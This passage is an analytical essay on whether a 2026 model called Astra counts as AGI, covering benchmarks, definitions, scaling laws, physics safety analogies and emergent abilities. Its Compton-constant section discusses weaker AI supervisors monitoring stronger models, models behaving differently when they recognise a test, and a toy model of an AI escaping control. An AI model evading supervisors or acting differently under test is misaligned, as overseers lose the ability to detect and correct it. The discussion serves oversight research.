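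Kelly and colleagues started with questions that models found difficult, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that leading models fail at 14% of everyday tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. This suggests that models have a specific weakness in visual perception, more than a general inconsistency.

Still, the results support a prediction by the AI researcher Toby Walsh in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. One such failure rules out AGI if the definition requires AI to match people at every cognitive task, but hardly matters if it requires only most tasks.

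### Tests that nobody had run

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. The company reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

There was no direct evidence for many of the older proposals. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Several other tests would be difficult to run on Astra. The coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, so Astra would need a robot body. The computer scientist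 Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people are paid for. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is the closest equivalent for office work, but EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. An internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, found the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI disclosed that month. Astra translated the proof into a form that a computer could check, which is impressive but takes a different skill from finding it.

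The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the tasks are:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without inventing facts;
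- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help;
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, with little or no human help;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help;
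- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks on the list. Astra had made progress on at least two. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, although its games are far simpler than commercial ones. The Navier–Stokes work is an example of translating a proof, but the task requires an AI to be able to translate any proof. Nobody had tested Astra systematically on the list.

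Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. This seems right, because three of the ten require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system that completed the other seven would still be one short of the eight needed to pass, and to complete an eighth it would have to do something that almost no human has done. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence against AGI, although passing would be strong evidence for it, as Marcus and Brundage intended.

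### Has AGI already arrived?

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports their reasoning that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of its subject, which could be chemistry, cooking or a quarrel between friends. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities. He concedes that people are different, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess.

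In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They point out that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person would qualify. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the same standard.

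The case of Henry Molaison supports them. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form most kinds of lasting memory, but his IQ remained normal and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's zero for memory storage might not disqualify it as AGI. But Molaison could not have held most jobs, so his case doesn't show that a system without memory storage could meet a definition of AGI based on work.

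Others think that Astra still lacks something essential. Marcus accepts that it is a real advance, and feels vindicated that it builds symbolic models of the games it plays, which he has long argued AI needs to do. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He suspects that Astra will do best where a computer can check the answer and will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Benchmarks contain few such tasks because open-ended work is hard to score, so high scores are weak evidence against his view.

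Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. He said it should be more compact than a person, have read less, and still learn and reason better, which is a higher standard than human-level intelligence. Astra partly met this standard on ARC-AGI-3, where it learned the games from fewer actions than people needed, but it had already trained on vastly more text than anyone could read. Whether that training counts against Astra depends on whether intelligence means the ability to learn from little experience or the ability to perform well now.

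Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it has no creative spark. The first complaint is a strange argument against human-level AI, because most definitions would count a system as AGI if it could do everything an accomplished researcher can. The second is more serious, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't fully settle it, because some of the best ones came from models other than Astra or from people working with AI. According to Faisal, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

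Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the effects of AI on society, reject the question. Their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone" contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had exploded, and its military importance was immediately clear. They expect nothing similar with AI, because its economic effects depend on how quickly organisations reorganise their work around it, which could take decades. Governments and companies therefore could not tell from a declaration of AGI what was about to happen.

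Todd thinks the human level does matter. A system that can do only some tasks is a tool for people, but one that can do almost everything could act independently, like an addition to the workforce, and could automate AI research. Life has not changed much yet, so he worries that calling current systems AGI will make people expect too little from actual AGI.

The main question is how long such a system would take to have large effects. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that it would take a long time is fairly convincing for hospitals and law firms, which are slow to change how they work. It is weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready. This is a good reason to track the automation of AI research directly instead of waiting for agreement on AGI.

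### How to judge the next claim

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that the vagueness of "AGI" matters more as AI gets closer to it. If one definition will be met three years after another, the difference is negligible to someone who expects AGI in 40 years, but it could determine the answer for someone deciding whether AGI exists today.

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, because people with similar training who use the same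 definition and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It scores each definition on how well it could settle a public dispute, and then examines who controls the definition:

- who wrote it, and what they would gain from a particular verdict;
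- who certifies that a system meets it;
- whether outsiders can verify the result;
- who can change the definition later.

He applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim succeeded under only one kind of definition. Evidence from 2026 weakens one of his other verdicts, but most of them still hold.

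| What the definition measures | Aguilera Briones's verdict | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on many tasks | AGI | Stronger results on mathematics and computer use |
| Levels of breadth and ability, as in Google DeepMind's scale | Not AGI | No standard set of tasks for assigning a level |
| A psychological profile, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | No official score |
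| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in ARC-AGI | Not AGI | Better than the human baseline, but only in one type of game |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided | No reported GDPval score |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a useful category | Refuses to give one | Not relevant |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them himself, so other people need to repeat the exercise before anyone relies on the results. His questions about control are useful even without the scores. Brockman's claim does badly on them because it came from the company that built Astra and included no criterion that outsiders could check.

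## Is training a larger model like an experiment in physics?

AI developers can't work out a model's abilities from its design. They choose its size, data and training method, pay to train it, and then test it to find out what it can do. Several leading figures in the industry trained as physicists and compare the work to physics. The comparison is useful for judging claims about AGI because physicists have agreed on standards for deciding whether an experiment has found something. In a few cases they have also written down why an experiment could not cause a catastrophe.

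### What people at the AI companies have said

Amodei began as a physics undergraduate, according to a16z's *Improving AI*. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that the success of scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact" with no satisfying explanation. Developers could sometimes predict a model's loss to several significant figures, a precision he said you don't see outside physics. But he found specific abilities, such as arithmetic and programming, very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where you can predict averages but not a particular day.

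Kaplan spent most of his career as a theoretical physicist. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) traces his work on scaling laws to what he calls a dumb question. People kept saying that big data was important, and he wanted to know how big it should be. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. He and his colleagues found trends that he calls "as precise as anything that you see in physics or astronomy".

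Dan Roberts, a physicist who joined OpenAI in 2024, prefers a comparison with steam engines. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, he says that engineers built them while the theory of heat was still crude. Thermodynamics related pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists later derived those relations from the average behaviour of molecules. Roberts thinks a model's parameters are like the molecules and its behaviour is like the temperature, so a similar theory of models should be possible.

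That theory is still at an early stage. IAIFI, a physics and AI institute, reports that Roberts and two colleagues reproduced the broad pattern of scaling laws using a simple statistical model with none of the machinery of a modern language model. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, writes that a theoretical explanation of how language models improve with more data has emerged only recently, and that scientists barely understand the models' abilities or weaknesses. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, says practitioners understand many details of scaling from experience but "not super well theoretically".

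Altman has used the language of discovery. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, he said it felt as if OpenAI "had discovered a new square in the periodic table", though he said the company didn't understand all the details then and still doesn't. In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, quoted by Lockwood, he wrote that "humanity discovered an algorithm" that could learn the rules behind any data.

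Sutskever doubts that scale alone will reveal much more. He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says an "age of research" is now returning, according to The Decoder. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. Altman finds such doubts "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

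Amodei and Kaplan compare the precision of scaling laws to that of physics. Roberts also mentions the Manhattan Project, but only for its scale and ambition. None of these remarks compares a model to a bigger telescope or particle collider. In that stronger comparison, a developer who trains a much larger model is like a physicist who builds a more powerful machine, because both have good reason to expect it to work but only a partial idea of what it will reveal.

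### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence for this comparison is that developers found scaling laws by measurement and used them to make a successful prediction. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

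$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word can't always be predicted. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

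For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94$$

DeepMind trained this model and called it Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only about a fifth as much text, and took almost the same amount of compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so Chinchilla should predict text better. It did, and it also beat Gopher on most benchmarks. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and many changed their approach.

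With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the predicted loss is about 1.81. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so this takes about 100 times as much compute, the same factor that Sutskever discussed. The gap between the loss and its floor of 1.69 falls from 0.25 to 0.12, and perplexity falls from about 6.9 to about 6.1.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later recovered much of the data from a published chart and found that the original constants did not fit it well. Their corrected fit predicts a higher minimum loss and a faster fall in loss as training text increases.

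| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with unlimited parameters and text | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two fits differ by less than 2% for a model of Chinchilla's size, but the disagreement matters more at larger scales. The original fit predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, which is below 1.817, the lowest loss any model could achieve under the corrected fit.

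Scaling laws also differ from most laws of physics in that developers hope to improve on them. Kaplan calls a better slope "the holy grail", because it would give a company more benefit from each extra unit of compute. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* complains that scaling laws "were supposed to be, well, laws". The constants in these laws describe particular training methods and a particular kind of text, so the laws are more like performance curves for a type of engine.

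When a model falls short of the trend, Kaplan first assumes that his team made a mistake in training it, and he says this has usually been right. Physicists treat surprising results the same way. In 2011 an experiment in Italy appeared to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the team eventually traced much of the error to a badly connected cable. But Kaplan's habit makes it harder to tell when a scaling law has failed. A developer would need to say in advance how many repairs it would try before accepting that the trend had ended.

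### The formula doesn't mention abilities

A developer can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.81 whether the model will be able to prove a theorem or run a small business. Roberts said in 2024 that scaling laws predict something like the loss, which is "hard to translate" into capabilities, and that he was waiting to find out what the next generation of models would be like to talk to. In *First principles on AI scaling*, Dynomight tried to relate loss to scores on a large benchmark but warned that the fit was highly uncertain.

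Chinchilla's predicted loss was only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but it scored nearly 68% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%. The formula that predicted the loss could not have predicted this score, so DeepMind had to give Chinchilla the test.

Amodei suggested that loss and ability diverge partly because the tokens that matter most for a skill like programming are rare, so they have little effect on the average loss. Suppose that one token in 1,000 determines whether a program works, and that a model's probability of getting it right rises from 10% to 74%. The loss on that token falls by 2, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. A programmer using the model would immediately notice an improvement that is barely visible in the loss. Some abilities also appear abruptly as models grow, which makes a smooth loss curve even less informative about them.

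Scaling laws are more informative when they predict the quantity people care about. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists use AI to work out which kind of particle started a spray of debris. CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports that this AI improves about as regularly as language models do. The physicists can therefore estimate how well it will identify particles for a given amount of data and compute. To make similar estimates about AGI, an AI company would need a scaling law for the tasks in its definition of AGI.

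### The Higgs boson had a description

Physicists found the Higgs boson at the LHC in 2012, 48 years after they predicted it (Dubach, *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*). The theory did not specify the particle's mass. But for each possible mass, it predicted how often collisions would produce a Higgs boson and what it would decay into, so the physicists knew what to look for.

They had also agreed on how much evidence they needed. Particle physicists claim a discovery when an excess of events reaches five standard deviations. If the particle did not exist, chance would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Two teams with separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each chose how to select events before looking at the data where a signal might appear, which made it hard to adjust the analysis until it gave the desired answer. Both teams passed the threshold and found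 a mass about 133 times that of a proton.

Without a Higgs boson or something that did the same job, the theory also predicted impossible probabilities, above 100%, for some collisions at energies the LHC could study. The LHC was therefore very likely to find either the Higgs boson or some other new physics. AI developers have a long trend in their favour, but no comparable argument that AGI, or any other specific result, must appear by a certain amount of compute.

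A powerful instrument can also produce disappointing or misleading results. Dubach points out that physicists have confirmed predictions in recent decades but have not found the supersymmetric particles or extra dimensions that many of them had hoped for. OpenAI recounts, in an article about AI tools for physicists, that an excess in the 2015 LHC data hinted at a new particle and led to about 500 papers. More data the next year showed that the excess was a chance fluctuation. Even before then, it looked less impressive to anyone who allowed for the many masses at which such a fluctuation could have appeared. A developer that tests a model on hundreds of benchmarks and announces the most striking result should similarly allow for the number of benchmarks it tried.

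### Nobody was looking for superconductivity

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes was measuring the electrical resistance of metals at very low temperatures. His laboratory had been the first to make liquid helium, so it could reach lower temperatures than any other. Physicists disagreed about whether resistance would fall gradually close to absolute zero or rise again as electrons stopped moving. Kamerlingh Onnes found that the resistance of mercury suddenly became too small to measure at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero.

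This seems closer to what people mean when they compare a larger model to a bigger instrument. Kamerlingh Onnes extended a known trend with better equipment and found something that no theory had predicted and that physicists could not explain well until 1957. Ganguli, citing the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", uses this branch of physics as a guide to AI because it studies how large numbers of simple parts produce properties that none of the parts has.

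The discovery depended on a good measurement rather than a prediction. Electrical resistance already had a definition and a unit, so another laboratory could cool some mercury and check the result. Physicists changed their minds about what they had found after Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld showed in 1933 that superconductors expel magnetic fields, which perfect conduction alone does not explain. From then on, a material needed more than zero resistance to count as a superconductor.

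### Which one does AGI resemble?

In *Entering New Fields* (1997), the philosopher of science Friedrich Steinle called this kind of work "exploratory experimentation". Scientists tend to do it when they lack a reliable theory or even settled concepts. They vary one condition after another, find out which ones matter, and look for stable rules. One of Steinle's examples is Charles Dufay, who rubbed and tested a huge range of materials in the 1730s and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity, so his original question of how electricity behaves had been too simple.

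Research on scaling fits this description well. Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and the amount of text, and found a stable rule. The results have also changed people's concepts. Amodei told Patel that he once pictured intelligence as a single scale on which the least and most intelligent people were very close together. On that view, AI should pass through the whole human range quickly. Instead, models reached human level at different times for different tasks, and he concluded that intelligence isn't a single spectrum.

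Physicists do exploratory work at the LHC too. According to Slashdot, Mark Thomson, who runs CERN, says AI now lets them ask "Is there something unexpected in this data?" instead of searching for a particular signature. They still need an accurate prediction of the ordinary data to know what is unexpected. A developer has a prediction like that for a model's loss but usually not for its abilities, so it's hard to say how surprising a new ability is.

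AGI has something in common with both cases. Like the Higgs boson, it was named and sought long before anyone claimed to have found it. But researchers don't agree on what result would identify it, so a training run is more like Kamerlingh Onnes's work. Even then, he could measure electrical resistance, and AGI developers have no measure as well defined. A company that trains a model and then decides that the result is AGI is doing exploratory research but presenting it as a confirmed prediction.

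Hassabis comes closer than most leaders to stating what would persuade him. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls it "an open empirical question" whether scaling alone will lead to AGI, and says he wouldn't be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were needed. Before he considered a system even a candidate, he would want several clear examples of invention, such as new physics, a conjecture that mathematicians found deeply meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. Then he would want exhaustive testing for flaws. He is right to put the striking result before the systematic check, but "elegant" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the judges, whereas particle physicists chose their threshold before they saw the data.

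The comparison with an instrument also fails because a model isn't an independent fact about nature. ATLAS and CMS found the same particle because the Higgs boson exists independently of both experiments. Two companies that use the same amount of compute can produce very different models, depending on the text they choose and the behaviour they reward. A training run shows what a particular recipe produces, and developers can change the recipe if they don't like the result.

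### Would the atmosphere catch fire?

If nobody knows exactly what a larger model will be able to do, developers need some other reason to think that training it is safe. Physicists working on the first atomic bombs faced an extreme version of this problem. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could heat more air and might spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

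Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They dated it August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so it could not have informed the decision to go ahead, although it built on wartime calculations. The report compares the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out.

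They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. Even with what they considered extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts, the ratio never fell below about 1.6. It fell that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, which would have required far larger bombs than anyone was planning. They also identified another way for the air to lose energy, which would increase the margin. They still thought more work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

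This was a good safety argument because it only had to show that the worst case was still safe, which didn't require an accurate model of the explosion. Konopinski and colleagues did not know exactly how fast nitrogen would react, so they assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high.

### Cosmic rays have already done the experiment

Before the LHC began operating, some people feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would grow, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody could rule out every such possibility from theory alone, so in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. By their estimate, cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes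 on Earth, and vastly more on other bodies, without destroying the Earth or the stars.

This argument had a gap. When a cosmic ray hits the Earth, anything it creates keeps moving fast and would probably pass straight through. A collider smashes particles together head-on, so it might create something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If dangerous black holes of this kind existed, these stars should not have survived as long as they have.

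The cosmic-ray argument works even if physicists are wrong about what the collisions might create, because it relies on what has already happened at higher energies. AI developers have no equivalent, because their earlier experiments are smaller models, which are like collisions at lower energies. A long series of harmless small models is some evidence that the next one will be harmless, but relying on it means extrapolating into the range where the developer hopes to find new abilities.

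### How much should anyone trust these arguments?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a very small estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one in 1,000 arguments of this kind contains a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if theirs were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the total risk. The total is about 100 times what the physicists calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

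In 1954, nuclear physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout injured people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this doesn't mean that the LHC was dangerous or that all safety arguments are useless. Having two independent arguments also helps, because both would have to fail. The LHC had one based on the Earth's survival and another based on dense stars. The science of AI is much less mature, so the chance that any given safety argument is flawed should be far higher than one in 1,000. A developer that reported a one-in-a-billion risk from a new model would be placing too much confidence in its own reasoning.

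### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, told the Guardian that AI companies should estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He argued that it wasn't enough for companies to say they felt good about it. He thought governments would be more willing to agree on safety rules if several companies reached similar estimates.

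The name comes from Arthur Compton, who led part of the wartime bomb project. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

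It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, and Bethe later insisted there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. The Guardian reported one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. Compton's number therefore better illustrates setting a limit in advance than working out whether an experiment meets it.

Tegmark's own estimate for AI was about 90%. He and three colleagues had studied whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), tested models in four games, including a debate and a search for malicious code, and estimated how often the supervisor would succeed. For a stronger system that would beat its supervisor about 10 times out of 11 in a general contest of ability, the best arrangement they modelled succeeded about 52% of the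 time in the debate game and 9–14% of the time in the other three.

These measurements are useful, but they fall far short of estimating the probability of losing control. A supervisor could miss some malicious code in a game without this leading to a loss of control in the real world. A company might have other safeguards, or might notice the problem later and shut the system down. But a real system would have many chances to succeed, and nobody has tested the method on an AI far more capable than people.

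To calculate a Compton constant, researchers would have to define "losing control" as precisely as LA-602 defined a self-sustaining fire, list the ways it could happen, and identify a worst case for each. Konopinski and colleagues could assume an extremely high reaction rate because physics limits how fast nuclei can react. Scaling laws include a limit on how well a model can predict text, but not on what it could do with that ability.

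Nitrogen reacts in the same way whoever builds the bomb, but the risk from a model also depends on people's choices, including how its developer trains it, who has access to it and whether a competitor is about to release another one. A capable model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers would have to calculate the probability for a particular model with particular safeguards, and recalculate it whenever either changed.

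A single number for the risk would mean little at present, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model could escape control only if it tried to, its supervisors missed the attempt, and nobody could undo the damage. The risk would be the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the earlier ones had happened. If researchers could say only that each probability was between 1% and 50%, the risk could be anywhere from one in a million, which is below Compton's limit, to one in eight.

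## Why do some abilities appear abruptly as models grow?

Developers have often found that a larger model could do a task on which smaller models had scored no better than chance. Researchers still disagree about why. Some of these jumps come from the way people score tests, and would look gradual under a different scoring rule. Others seem to reflect quick changes inside the model, and luck affects whether and when those changes happen.

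### More is different

The abrupt appearance of abilities is usually called "emergence", a term that came into AI from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) argued that although all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, nobody could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. He wrote that "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry", because he thought new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own research.

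One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. The sugar molecules in living things, with about 40 atoms, never flip. All four obey the same laws, but a physicist who had studied only ammonia would not expect large molecules to keep a fixed shape.

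In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to AI. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, then defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition that much later research has used. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

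### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed close to chance as models grew and then rose well above it. The table gives the scale at which four of these abilities appeared. LaMDA and PaLM were Google models.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
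| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the word-meaning test, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM without the design changes they had proposed. The 62-billion-parameter version did not show a jump in performance, but the 540-billion-parameter version, with about ten times the compute, did. GPT-3's failure therefore did not mean that this kind of model couldn't do the task.

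These models are now obsolete, and current ones do all four tasks well. Even in 2022, Wei and colleagues did not think the scales were fixed, because a developer with better training data might get the same ability from a smaller model.

Models seem to gain the ability to add especially abruptly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. But the largest model was about 13 times the size of the second largest, so the results don't show how steeply scores rose between those two sizes.

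### Does the jump come from the scoring rule?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent. Then:

$$P(\text{every step right}) = p^{n}$$

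For a task with 30 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

The number of wrong steps falls all the way down the table, but the number of completed tasks stays near zero until accuracy passes 90%, then rises suddenly. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 80% of steps right has an 88% chance of completing none of 100 such tasks, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely.

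The same reasoning makes the addition scores less surprising. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss on each token falls as a power of its size. The negative logarithm of its success rate should then fall the same way. It is 4.6 and 2.5 for the two smaller models, and extending the trend to 175 billion parameters gives 0.34. That corresponds to a success rate of about 72%, fairly close to the actual 80%. This calculation was made in hindsight from only two points, and the rounding in the 1% figure alone could move the result by about ten percentage points. Still, a score can rise from 8% to 80% without any sudden change inside the models.

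Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only exact answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted the errors in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at exact answers.

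They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two scoring rules. Exact match requires the whole answer to be right. Multiple-choice grading gives a point only if the model's most probable option is correct, so scoring is all-or-nothing even when a question has only one step. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 31% scores 0, but if the right option rises to 32%, it scores 1.

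Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps on purpose. Image-recognition networks improve gradually with size, but they seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

This is good evidence against many of the original examples. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence, though, if BIG-Bench's contributors scored most of their tests in these two ways anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues also state explicitly that they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. An article on the work by Stanford HAI, an AI institute at their university, has the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because nobody has a list of steps towards AGI on which they could track models' accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview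 from October, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Many real tasks are all-or-nothing

Even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly, the jump in completed tasks can matter a lot. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the right person, and a proof with one invalid step fails. An attacker who needs 30 steps to break into a network gains little from completing 27. Exact match is the right scoring rule for tasks like these, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best rule depends on what people want. Counting wrong steps is still useful because it can give a warning before the first complete success.

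A developer can also cause this kind of jump by improving the harness around a model, without training a larger one. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right, and a better harness catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes. The system then gets 99% of steps right, so its chance of completing all 30 steps rises from 4% to 74%. A developer that had tested only the bare model for a dangerous ability would badly underestimate the product's ability.

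### Many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

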